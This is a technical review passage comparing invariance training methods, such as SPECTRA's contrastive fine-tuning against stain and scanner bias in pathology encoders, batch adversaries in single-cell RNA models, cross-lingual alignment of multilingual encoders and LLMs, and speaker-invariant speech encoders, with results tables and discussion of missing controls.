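*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* introduces SPECTRA, a method whose loss and code have been published. SPECTRA was trained on PLISM, a public dataset made from thin, adjacent sections of a block containing 46 types of human tissue. The sections were stained with 13 variants of the standard dyes, and each was scanned on seven scanners, giving 91 aligned images divided into the same 16,278 locations. Scans of the same section form exact pairs, but images with different stains match only approximately because adjacent sections contain partly different cells.

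SPECTRA trains LoRA additions that amount to less than 5% of the encoder's size. Each training step draws two conditions, $a$ and $b$, where a condition is one combination of scanner and stain, and 900 locations. For the patch at location $i$ under condition $a$, the correct match is the same location under condition $b$, and the 899 negatives are the other locations under condition $b$. The loss for that patch is

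$$-\log \frac{\exp(s(z_{a,i}, z_{b,i})/\tau)}{\sum_j w_{ij}\exp(s(z_{a,i}, z_{b,j})/\tau)},$$

with a temperature $\tau$ of 0.07. If every weight $w_{ij}$ is 1, this is ordinary InfoNCE.

All the candidates come from one scanner and one stain, so neither the scanner nor the stain helps to identify the match. DARLING relies on the same principle, but colour that varies within a hospital is less useful to SPECTRA's encoder than to DARLING's, because SPECTRA's match has gone through a different stain or scanner.

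SPECTRA computes the loss once from the encoder's overall summary of a patch and once from the pooled features of its parts, then averages the two. Negatives that seem to show the same tissue type as the query count about 20 times as much in the first calculation and not at all in the second. This refinement had little effect on the index in single-run tests, and it lowered THUNDER classification scores in 14 of 15 comparisons, so ordinary InfoNCE might have worked as well.

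The developers kept two scanners and three stains out of training. That left 50 conditions for training and 41 that involved at least one unfamiliar scanner or stain. On those 41, the seven encoders had to find a patch's match among 256 candidates. Their success rates rose from 75–98% to above 99% across scanners, and from 56–83% to 88–93% across stains. The invariance therefore extended to conditions missing from training, though the test used the same tissue as training, and all of it came from one institution.

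### How the two methods compare

SPECTRA raised the index of all seven encoders on PathoROB, with gains ranging from 0.048 for Virchow2 to 0.366 for Phikon-v2. The two groups had five encoders in common. The table uses Filiot and colleagues' starting values, which are close to those in the other study.

| Encoder | Index before | Waiv's recipe | SPECTRA | HEST before | Waiv's recipe | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
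| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.375 | 0.394 | 0.391 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.395 | 0.417 | 0.412 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.403 | 0.414 | 0.409 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.415 | 0.429 | 0.423 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.414 | 0.429 | 0.424 |

SPECTRA's results are very similar to Waiv's, and its open code makes Waiv's figures more believable than they would be alone. SPECTRA's gains on the index need more caution because its developers used the index to decide when to stop training. They measured it every 50 steps, and every encoder they kept came from the first 200 steps of a 500-step schedule. They acknowledge that selecting encoders this way biases the reported gains upwards. They did not use HEST or the other downstream benchmarks to make the selection, so the small improvements there are independent evidence.

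On the Camelyon slides, SPECTRA raised Phikon-v2's index from 0.02 to 0.78, but a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy, averaged over tumour and normal patches, rose only from 95.5% to 96.5%. As in the invented example, the original encoder surrounded each patch with neighbours from the same centre, and 94% of those neighbours had the same class as the patch.

By a rough estimate from the published figures, one neighbour in 700 came from another centre before the extra training, and one in six or seven did afterwards. Even after that training, most of a patch's neighbours come from its own centre. The index is high because neighbours from other centres outnumber the misleading ones from the patch's own centre. An encoder with a high index may therefore still represent the hospital clearly enough for a linear classifier to use.

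### Gains and losses downstream

SPECTRA's clearest downstream gain was on 38 slide-level tasks from CPTAC, another cancer collection. The tasks include predicting mutations and tumour grade. The AUC rose for all seven encoders, from an average of about 0.67 to 0.69. For two classes, the AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

On THUNDER, linear-probe scores changed by −0.4 to +1.7 points, depending on the encoder. With only 16 labelled examples per class, the range was −1.0 to +5.5. Invariance might well matter more when labels are scarce, because scanner and class are more likely to be correlated by chance in a small labelled set. But the gains varied too much between encoders to establish this.

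Calibration got worse for four of the seven encoders, as measured by the average gap between the detector's confidence and its accuracy. A detector is well calibrated if, among the patches to which it gives a 90% chance of tumour, about 90% contain tumour. For three of the encoders that got worse, the change was larger than the variation between training runs. The gap grew most for UNI2-h on a set of breast-tissue images, from 8.4 to 23.4 percentage points, though that estimate is uncertain because there were only 132 test images. Hospital A's pathologists might use the detector's probabilities to decide which slides to review first, and those probabilities could mislead them even if the detector ranked cases better.

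Another drop in scores is harder to interpret. On a task with 32 cancer types from TCGA, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. In TCGA, each code for the source of a slide belongs to one institution and one cancer type, so anything in an image that reveals the code also reveals the cancer. An encoder that hides the source would lose this shortcut and score lower, without being any worse at recognising cancers. The extra training could equally have erased real biological information, and SPECTRA's developers say they can't separate these explanations with their experiments. Testing both versions of the encoder on the same cancers from institutions outside TCGA would help, because the shortcut would be useless there.

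### Average scores and scores at a new hospital

A higher average score doesn't guarantee a better detector for a new hospital. Suppose 90% of a benchmark's test patches come from familiar hospitals, where accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, and the rest come from a new hospital, where it falls from 80% to 75%. The overall score still rises, from 89% to 91.2%. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness index doesn't directly measure how well a model for a particular task performs under a shift. SPECTRA's developers likewise say their evidence concerns consistent representations and probe scores, not diagnostic accuracy.

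The closest approximation to a test at hospital B may be the WILDS lymph-node patches, one of THUNDER's 16 datasets. If THUNDER keeps the usual WILDS split, the test patches come from a hospital that is absent from the labelled data. SPECTRA raised Virchow2's linear-probe score from 89.8 to 98.6. It lowered OpenMidnight 1.1's linear-probe score from 98.2 to 91.6 but raised its nearest-neighbour score from 93.1 to 96.0. The other five encoders' linear-probe scores changed by between −0.7 and +1.2 points. Most scores on this task were already above 95 before SPECTRA, so an invariance objective had little room to improve them.

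Neither study compares its method with equally long extra training that lacks the invariance. SPECTRA trains an encoder to pick out one location among 900, and this difficult task might itself improve the encoder's tissue features, whatever the scanner. A suitable control would train the same additions on PLISM, but use two edited copies of a patch from one scanner and stain as the matching pair. SPECTRA's ablations changed the weights on negatives, the batch composition and the size of the additions, but all kept the matching pairs that cross conditions.

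The encoders also stayed frozen in the downstream tests, with a regression, a linear probe or a small attention network on top. Many pathology groups work this way because slides are so large that storing features once takes much less computation than retraining the encoder. The tests therefore don't show what would happen if hospital A updated the whole encoder on its own slides. SPECTRA's invariance comes from at most 200 small training steps, so fine-tuning could plausibly undo it just as quickly. The invariance could also survive if fitting hospital A's patches doesn't require changing the features that handle other stains, as with the unseen direction in Kumar and colleagues' linear network.

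### Single-cell models and the batch

Biologists face a similar problem with single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. A batch is a group of cells that share a source or a procedure, such as one study, donor or machine. Cells of the same type can look different from one batch to the next for purely technical reasons. The procedure destroys the cell, so these measurements can't come in matched pairs as stained slides can. Many developers therefore rely on batch labels.

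*LeCellModel* (Karin, Bakulin and Yosef, 2026) adapts LeJEPA to this problem. For each cell, the encoder receives the full list of gene activities and six copies with 60% of the genes hidden. It learns to represent all seven alike, while SIGReg keeps the representations of different cells spread out. A batch classifier with gradient reversal discourages representations that reveal the batch. The encoder has only two layers, and the team trained it separately on each dataset.

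Karin and colleagues argue that this objective suits batch removal better than reconstruction does, because an encoder that must reproduce a cell's measurements has to keep their technical variation. scVI, a widely used older method, partly avoids this problem by giving its decoder the batch label, much as DiMAE gives each domain its own decoder.

To evaluate the encoder, they used scIB, a set of ten measures of how well a method integrates batches. Five measure whether cells of the same type stay together ("Bio"), and five measure whether batches mix ("Batch"). The overall score is

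$$\text{Total} = 0.6 \times \text{Bio} + 0.4 \times \text{Batch}.$$

Removing the batch classifier from LeCellModel had a large effect on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Batch classifier | Bio | Batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, 584,944 cells | With | 0.727 | 0.632 | 0.689 |
| | Without | 0.685 | 0.472 | 0.600 |
| Heart, 704,296 cells | With | 0.849 | 0.627 | 0.760 |
| | Without | 0.727 | 0.446 | 0.614 |
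| Pancreas, 16,382 cells | With | 0.807 | 0.640 | 0.741 |
| | Without | 0.656 | 0.371 | 0.542 |

The drops of 0.09 to 0.20 in the total are many times larger than the variation between runs of the full model, although the version without the classifier was run only once per dataset. This test of an invariance term is better controlled than those in either pathology study. It shows that the other two parts of the loss don't remove batch differences by themselves, as expected, since LeJEPA doesn't use domain labels.

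### Why mixing is weak evidence of robustness

Part of the result is close to circular. The adversary trains the encoder to hide the batch, and 40% of the total score measures how well the encoder hides it on the same cells. On the lung data, this part of the score accounts for 0.064 of the 0.089 drop.

The biological part fell too, which is more encouraging, since an adversary could easily have erased differences between cell types. But several of these measures group the cells automatically and compare the groups with the known types. If an encoder splits one cell type into five groups, one for each batch, the agreement falls even if a classifier could still classify every cell correctly. Mixing batches can therefore raise the biological score without making the cell types easier to recognise.

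The total score can also favour the encoder that preserves cell types less well. On the pancreas data, scVI had a higher biological score than LeCellModel (0.831 against 0.807) and a lower batch score (0.594 against 0.640). LeCellModel had a slightly higher total (0.741 against 0.736), but the difference was smaller than the variation between LeCellModel's own runs. On the lung data, the two had nearly equal biological scores, so LeCellModel's lead of 0.031 comes from batch mixing alone. On this evidence, a researcher who only wants to identify cell types would have no reason to prefer LeCellModel.

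Batches, like hospitals that treat different cancers, may differ for biological reasons, such as the share of diseased lungs in a study. Perfect mixing would hide part of that difference. Karin and colleagues describe a version of the adversary that also receives the cell type and so penalises batch differences only within each type, but they used the simpler version throughout.

There is some evidence that disease information survived. In lung data from 19 studies, a score calculated from the trained encoder picked out an unusual group of immune cells. Cells from patients with pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease, made up 34.7% of this group, compared with 5.3% of all cells of the same broad type. This finding would be unlikely if training had fully erased the disease signal, but it doesn't show how much of the signal was lost.

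Answering the hospital question would require training a cell-type classifier on some batches, then testing it on a batch that neither the classifier nor the encoder has seen. LeCellModel's integration scores come from the datasets it trained on, and Karin and colleagues leave mapping new cells into a frozen representation to future work. In their comparison on the lung data, scGPT, a large model pre-trained on many other datasets, scored 0.554 without further training against LeCellModel's 0.689, but LeCellModel had already trained on those cells.

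### Tests on cells from new datasets

Li, Ziyadeh and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing robustness to distribution shift in *Nephrobase Cell+*. They pre-trained a kidney model on about 39.5 million cells from four species, with gradient reversal against both the batch and the type of measurement, then tested it on one human and one mouse dataset kept out of training. Without further adaptation, the model correctly labelled more than 90% of the human cells from the proximal tubule, a segment of the kidney's filtering units, and did similarly well on several other major types. When the researchers grouped the human cells automatically, agreement with the known types was 0.82, compared with 0.40 for scGPT and 0.22 for Geneformer, another large pre-trained model.

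These figures show that a model trained with a batch adversary can work on new data, but not that the adversary is the reason. Nephrobase Cell+ specialises in the kidney, while the competing models cover many organs. Its pre-training also used cell-type labels, with one loss term that classified the cells and another that pulled cells with the same label together. The 90% figure measures exactly what the model learned from those labels.

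It is also doubtful that the model removes batch differences well. Li and colleagues report a value of 0.01 on iLISI, a measure of mixing, for a combined set of human and mouse cells. They take very low values as a sign of good mixing and conclude that the species are indistinguishable in the representation. Under the usual convention, which scIB and Karin and colleagues use, a higher iLISI means better mixing and uncorrected data score close to zero, so 0.01 would mean that the two species hardly mix at all. The model may therefore recognise cell types across species even though its representation keeps the species apart, as Shen and colleagues found for photographs and sketches.

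*BMFM-RNA* (Danziger, Dandala and colleagues, 2025) shows how much other parts of pre-training can contribute. It compares two matched models trained on the same 1% sample of a large cell collection. One learned to predict hidden genes from the visible ones. The other had to reconstruct the activity of every gene from a single summary vector, which forces that vector to describe the whole cell. The second model's average batch score was 0.064 higher than the first's, and the F1 score of a linear cell-type classifier was 0.128 higher. Changing how a model reconstructs a cell can therefore improve both batch mixing and classification, so improvement in both is not a sign that an invariance term has worked.

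Danziger and colleagues then added cell-type labels to pre-training. The F1 score of the model that predicts hidden genes rose by 0.129 from 0.742, nearly matching the model trained with the better objective. Labels alone can therefore produce a gain as large as developers might hope to get from a batch adversary. Repeating the pre-training of Nephrobase Cell+ with the labels but without the adversary, and comparing the two models on the same unseen kidneys, would test whether the adversary adds to the benefit of the labels.

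## Language and speech models trained to ignore language, speaker and noise

Languages are also domains, and developers often have labelled examples only in English but need a model that also works in Swahili or Kazakh, much as hospital A has labels and hospital B has none. Language has an advantage over pathology for testing invariance objectives because translators have produced millions of pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Researchers can train on these pairs instead of imitating the difference between domains.

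The usual test is to fine-tune a multilingual encoder, such as mBERT or the stronger XLM-R, on English labels and evaluate it in other languages without training on any labels from those languages. Accuracy in English is ID accuracy, and accuracy in the other languages is OOD accuracy. Both encoders were pre-trained to predict hidden words in text from about 100 languages, which doesn't explicitly reward them for representing translations alike. One common task is XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *InfoXLM*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2020) measured XLM-R's XNLI accuracy as 84.7% in English and 65.7% in Swahili.

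### Aligning words across translations

Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?*, added an alignment stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. They paired English with eight other languages, using up to a million sentence pairs for each, and used software to estimate which words correspond. Their loss is InfoNCE, with a word's translation in place of a second augmented view. In the "weak" version, every negative comes from the other language, so recording the language doesn't help the model find the match, as with the domain in SPECTRA. The "strong" version adds negatives from the word's own language, so recording the language raises the loss.

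Wu and Dredze then fine-tuned all the weights on English labels for four tasks and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table gives average scores over nine languages, including English. The standard deviations across runs were 0.4 to 1.4 points.

| Encoder | XNLI | Finding names | Parts of speech | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 70.1 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 52.6 |
| mBERT, weak alignment | 70.5 | 68.0 | 78.8 | 53.1 |
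| mBERT, strong alignment | 70.4 | 67.7 | 79.0 | 53.0 |
| XLM-R base | 76.4 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 57.3 |
| XLM-R base, weak alignment | 76.1 | 66.0 | 81.5 | 57.4 |
| XLM-R base, strong alignment | 76.0 | 66.1 | 81.4 | 57.4 |
| XLM-R large | 80.4 | 71.0 | 82.6 | 59.4 |

Alignment raised mBERT's scores by at most 0.7 points and changed XLM-R's by at most 0.4 in either direction. Switching to the larger XLM-R, trained on the same data, raised every score by 1.4 to 4.6 points. An older method that minimises the squared distance between translated words did no better than using no alignment. Earlier researchers had reported gains on XNLI after running each method once, and Wu and Dredze attribute such gains to chance variation between runs.

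The baseline had no extra training, so a gain after the alignment stage could have come from the extra text instead of the alignment term. The lack of a gain is easier to interpret, but task scores alone can't show whether the encoder never became invariant, lost its invariance in fine-tuning, or stayed invariant without any benefit to the task.

### A controlled gain from InfoXLM

Chi and colleagues isolated the alignment term. They continued XLM-R's pre-training for 150,000 steps with three objectives. The first was ordinary prediction of hidden words. The second joined a sentence to its translation and hid words in both, so that the model could use one language to fill gaps in the other. The third, a contrastive objective, trained the encoder to pick out a sentence's translation from among a large store of other sentences. They applied the contrastive objective to the eighth of the encoder's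 12 layers, because the last layers have to predict words in a particular language.

A control model was trained on the same data with the first two objectives but not the third. The researchers fully fine-tuned all the models on labelled English data. In the table, retrieval is the accuracy at finding a sentence's English translation by similarity alone, before fine-tuning. The last column is the F1 score on a question-answering task in seven languages.

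| Encoder | Retrieval | XNLI, English | XNLI, 14 other languages | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 57.6% | 84.7% | 74.3% | 65.1 |
| Further training without the contrastive term | 65.3% | 86.5% | 75.2% | 67.4 |
| Further training with it (InfoXLM) | 77.8% | 86.4% | 75.8% | 68.1 |

The contrastive term made the representations much better aligned and raised XNLI accuracy by about half a point in languages other than English, with no gain in English. This is the desired pattern for an invariance objective, but the effect is tiny and uncertain. If the runs varied as much as XLM-R's did in Wu and Dredze's experiment, the standard error of a difference between two five-run averages would be about 0.3 points.

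Better alignment did not always improve transfer, either. When Chi and colleagues dropped the second objective, retrieval improved further. But in a smaller version of the model, dropping it lowered the XNLI average from 76.45% to 75.85%.

### Weaker encoders and rarer languages gain more

*AlignFreeze* (Bakos, Gaschi and colleagues, 2025) applied Wu and Dredze's strong alignment to three encoders, using up to 34 languages, and then fully fine-tuned them on English. DistilMBERT is a smaller, weaker version of mBERT. The table gives the change in average score relative to fine-tuning without alignment, over five runs.

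| Encoder | Parts of speech | Finding names | XNLI | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilMBERT | +3.8 | +2.2 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| mBERT | +2.6 | +0.7 | +1.1 | −4.2 |
| XLM-R base | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.7 | −1.8 |

The benefit is smaller for stronger encoders. Bakos and colleagues suspect that alignment overwrites basic features of language that the lower layers had learned. Freezing the lower half of XLM-R during alignment raised its part-of-speech tagging accuracy by a further 0.4 points and recovered 0.4 of the 0.7 points lost on XNLI. Freezing didn't help with question answering, so damage to the lower layers can explain only some of the losses.

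An alignment objective may also add less to a strong encoder. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied models each trained on one language, without translations. A single rotation, fitted on translated sentences, could map one model's representations onto another's, and the match improved with more data and larger models. Some of this alignment therefore seems to arise without the objective as models grow.

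Nguyen, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking what Matters*, aligned mBERT and XLM-R using up to 65 languages, including 29 with little available text, and fully fine-tuned them on English with four random seeds. The best choice of alignment languages raised average scores by up to 10 points for rare languages absent from the original pre-training, but scores fell slightly for languages with more text.

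For many of these languages, the encoder first saw the language during alignment. The baseline in this comparison had no alignment stage, so some of the 10 points could come from that exposure. This problem is smaller in a second test, where Nguyen and colleagues evaluated the encoders on ten languages of the Americas that neither pre-training nor alignment had included. Alignment again helped substantially, and aligning on a diverse subset of languages worked better there than aligning on all 65. This test is the closest parallel to a new hospital whose slides were not used at any stage of training, and it suggests that variety among the training domains can matter more than their number.

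### The same alignment with a frozen encoder and a fine-tuned one

Fine-tuning updated all the weights in these encoders. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested frozen encoders as well. They trained XLM-R on translated sentences from one of four language pairs, such as German and English or Korean and Kazakh, using every combination of three loss terms: sentence alignment, word alignment and prediction of hidden words. They then trained a classifier on labelled English sentences to identify a sentence's topic and tested it in nine other languages. Each range covers the four language pairs, and each result is an average over three seeds.

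| Training before adaptation | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 88% |
| Hidden words only | 68–74% | 88–89% |
| Hidden words and sentence alignment | 83–87% | 88–89% |

The last two rows differ only in the alignment term. With a frozen encoder, the term raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points, depending on the language pair. After full fine-tuning, it changed accuracy by at most one point.

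This result could have occurred without fine-tuning destroying the invariance. Even after fine-tuning, translations were generally closer together in the aligned encoder's eighth layer than in the original XLM-R's. Full fine-tuning also brought the unaligned encoder to 88%, slightly above the best frozen one, which left little for alignment to improve. In the stain example, by contrast, full fine-tuning gave a worse output for hospital B than a linear probe did. One likely reason for the difference is that XLM-R already represents many languages in similar ways, so changes learned from English labels carry over to them.

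The alignment term could also lower accuracy. On part-of-speech tagging, training only to predict hidden words raised the frozen encoder's accuracy from 63% to between 69% and 73%, and adding sentence alignment reduced those gains by one to seven points. Two translations share a meaning but often differ in grammar and word order, so an encoder that represents them alike may lose information that a grammatical task needs. Word alignment alone was even more harmful, lowering the frozen encoder's topic accuracy by 6 to 20 points.

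Veitsman and colleagues attribute the weak results after full fine-tuning to conflict between the two objectives. They compared the directions in which the objectives would change the weights. These were often nearly at right angles or opposed for part-of-speech tagging, and agreed more for topic classification. This explanation is incomplete. A small step at right angles to the alignment direction leaves the alignment loss almost unchanged, so it doesn't undo alignment. Topic classification also lost the large benefit it had with the frozen encoder under full fine-tuning, even though its directions agreed more.

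### Aligning large language models

Researchers usually align models after pre-training, when, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), it may be too late to align the languages perfectly. Models that generate text also lack a natural summary vector for a whole sentence. Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers*, used models in which each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. They averaged the router's choices over a sentence and added a penalty to ordinary training on text:

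$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \alpha\, \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p_{\text{English},\,l} \,\Vert\, \bar p_{\text{translation},\,l}\big),$$

where $M$ is a set of middle layers and $\bar p_l$ is the share of the sentence that layer $l$ sends to each expert. The penalty is low when a sentence and its translation use the same experts.

They continued training four models with and without the penalty, on the same 200,000 examples per language. With the penalty, average benchmark scores were higher in 13 of 14 combinations of model and language and tied in the other, with a mean gain of 0.9 points. The penalty also made the underlying representations more similar to English, at least in the model for which they show this. The two versions differed almost only in the penalty, although only the version with it used the English sentences. The consistency of the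 gains is more persuasive than the size of any one. But the researchers didn't fine-tune the models on a task before evaluating them, so the gains might not persist after fine-tuning. The results also depended on what they aligned. In one model, aligning router choices raised the Hungarian score from 37.4 to 38.1, whereas aligning averaged representations lowered it to 36.9.

In *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Liu and Niehues (2025) added alignment during adaptation instead. They trained LoRA adapters for two models, alternating between training on a task and training with a contrastive loss on translated sentences. The task was to extract details, such as a date or a place, from requests to a digital assistant. The models learned it from labels in five languages, and the table gives results for 15 others. Retrieval here is accuracy at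 matching translations, averaged over the model's layers and over pairs of the 20 languages.

| Model | Task F1 without alignment | With alignment | Retrieval without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 60.2 | 61.7 | 39.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 53.5 | 55.3 | 20.9% | 20.5% |

Both models improved on the task by similar amounts, but only Llama became better aligned as measured by retrieval. Either the retrieval score doesn't capture the kind of alignment that helped Qwen, or the extra training helped for another reason. Ordinary task training barely changed Llama's retrieval score, from 39.1% to 39.4%, so fine-tuning does not always erase similarity between languages. However, this fine-tuning trained only small additions to the weights, and updating all the weights could have a larger effect.

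*Can you map it to English?* (2025) provides more direct evidence that alignment matters. Replacing a model's internal representation of an input with that of its English translation corrected wrong predictions more often than control replacements did. However, the English representation may be better in other ways, since these models learn from far more English text. The result therefore doesn't show that training for alignment would help as much.

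Some answers should depend on the language of the question. A model asked in Korean for the emergency number, for example, shouldn't give the American one. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tested Gemma 12B in six languages on general academic questions and questions about local customs. Training on translated instructions raised accuracy on the academic questions by an average of 0.9 points. Adding Liu and Niehues' alignment loss increased that gain to 2.3 points but led to a larger drop in accuracy on the local questions. The largest drop, 3.4 points, came from another method, which trains the model to prefer answers in the language of the question. Han and colleagues removed country names from the local questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language. If a user names the country, losing the language signal should matter less.

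### Removing the speaker from speech

A speech recogniser needs the words but usually not the speaker's identity, so researchers have tried to remove speaker information from encoders such as HuBERT. HuBERT learns by predicting labels for hidden parts of a recording. These labels, produced beforehand by grouping similar sounds, can reflect the speaker's voice as well as the words.

*ContentVec* (2022) makes three changes to HuBERT's training. It removes speaker information from the labels, removes it from the encoder's representation, and gives it directly to the network that predicts the labels, so the encoder needs to supply less of it. DiMAE's separate decoders serve the same purpose for image styles. All three changes contributed to the result, but the paper reports a slight loss of content, so removing speaker information also removed some information about the words.

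A cheaper method, Spin, starts from a finished encoder and updates only its last few layers. *Self-supervised Fine-tuning for Improved Content Representations by Speaker-invariant Clustering* (2023) introduced it, and *DC-Spin* (2024) describes the steps. Software makes a second version of a recording by randomly scaling its pitch and its formants, the resonant frequencies that help to give a voice its character. The words and their timing stay the same. For each short stretch of sound $b$, the encoder assigns probabilities to a set of learned codes, and the loss is

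$$-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{b}\sum_{k} q(k \mid \tilde z_b)\,\log p(k \mid z_b),$$

plus the same expression with the two versions exchanged. Here $B$ is the number of stretches, $z_b$ comes from the original voice and $\tilde z_b$ from the altered one. Suppose there are two codes and the altered voice gives the first a probability of 0.9. If the original voice also gives it 0.9, the inner sum contributes 0.33 to the loss. If the original gives it only 0.5, the contribution is 0.69. Smoothing the target probabilities $q$ forces the encoder to use all the codes, which prevents collapse.

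Spin made HuBERT better at recognising the basic sounds of speech, and it outperformed ContentVec. When only a prediction network on top of the encoder was trained, accuracy at identifying the speaker from the last layer fell to 10%, slightly lower than for ContentVec. That loss would be serious for a device that has to recognise its owner. Some speaker information remains, though, because guessing among the test's more than a thousand speakers would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

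Comparing Spin with HuBERT doesn't isolate the effect of speaker invariance, because Spin also adds training and a new set of codes. A suitable control would run Spin on two copies of each recording without altering the voice in either. Recognition can also improve overall without narrowing the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar speakers. To test whether the gap narrows, researchers would have to leave some accents or voices out of the labelled data and compare accuracy on those with accuracy on the rest.

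*R-Spin* (2023) extends the method to noise by also adding noise to the training recordings, so the encoder has to assign similar codes to clean and noisy speech. Updating the whole encoder this way could make it collapse, so R-Spin adds a second loss that requires the encoder to predict separate labels for the sounds. As with stains, this method depends on how well the artificial noise matches the noise present in actual use.

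### Adding recordings from the target domain

Developers can also collect more varied recordings without changing the objective. *Robust wav2vec 2.0* (2021) distinguishes methods that try to make features robust from those that expose a model to diverse data and process the sound as little as possible. It takes the second approach and studies how the domain of the unlabelled pre-training recordings affects speech recognition. Earlier work on this problem kept the encoder's features fixed during supervised training.

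For a call centre, the first approach would mean altering voices and adding artificial line noise, while the second would mean pre-training on unlabelled calls. Real calls vary in ways that nobody thought to imitate, such as how callers interrupt each other, and an encoder trained on them can still represent who is speaking. But this approach needs recordings from the target domain, and it does not explicitly train the encoder to represent a sentence from a call and the same sentence from a studio alike. A fair comparison would pre-train four encoders, one for each combination of with or without the calls and with or without the invariance term, then fine-tune each on labelled studio speech and test it on calls. If the term helped only when pre-training left out the calls, developers who could obtain unlabelled calls would have little reason to use it.
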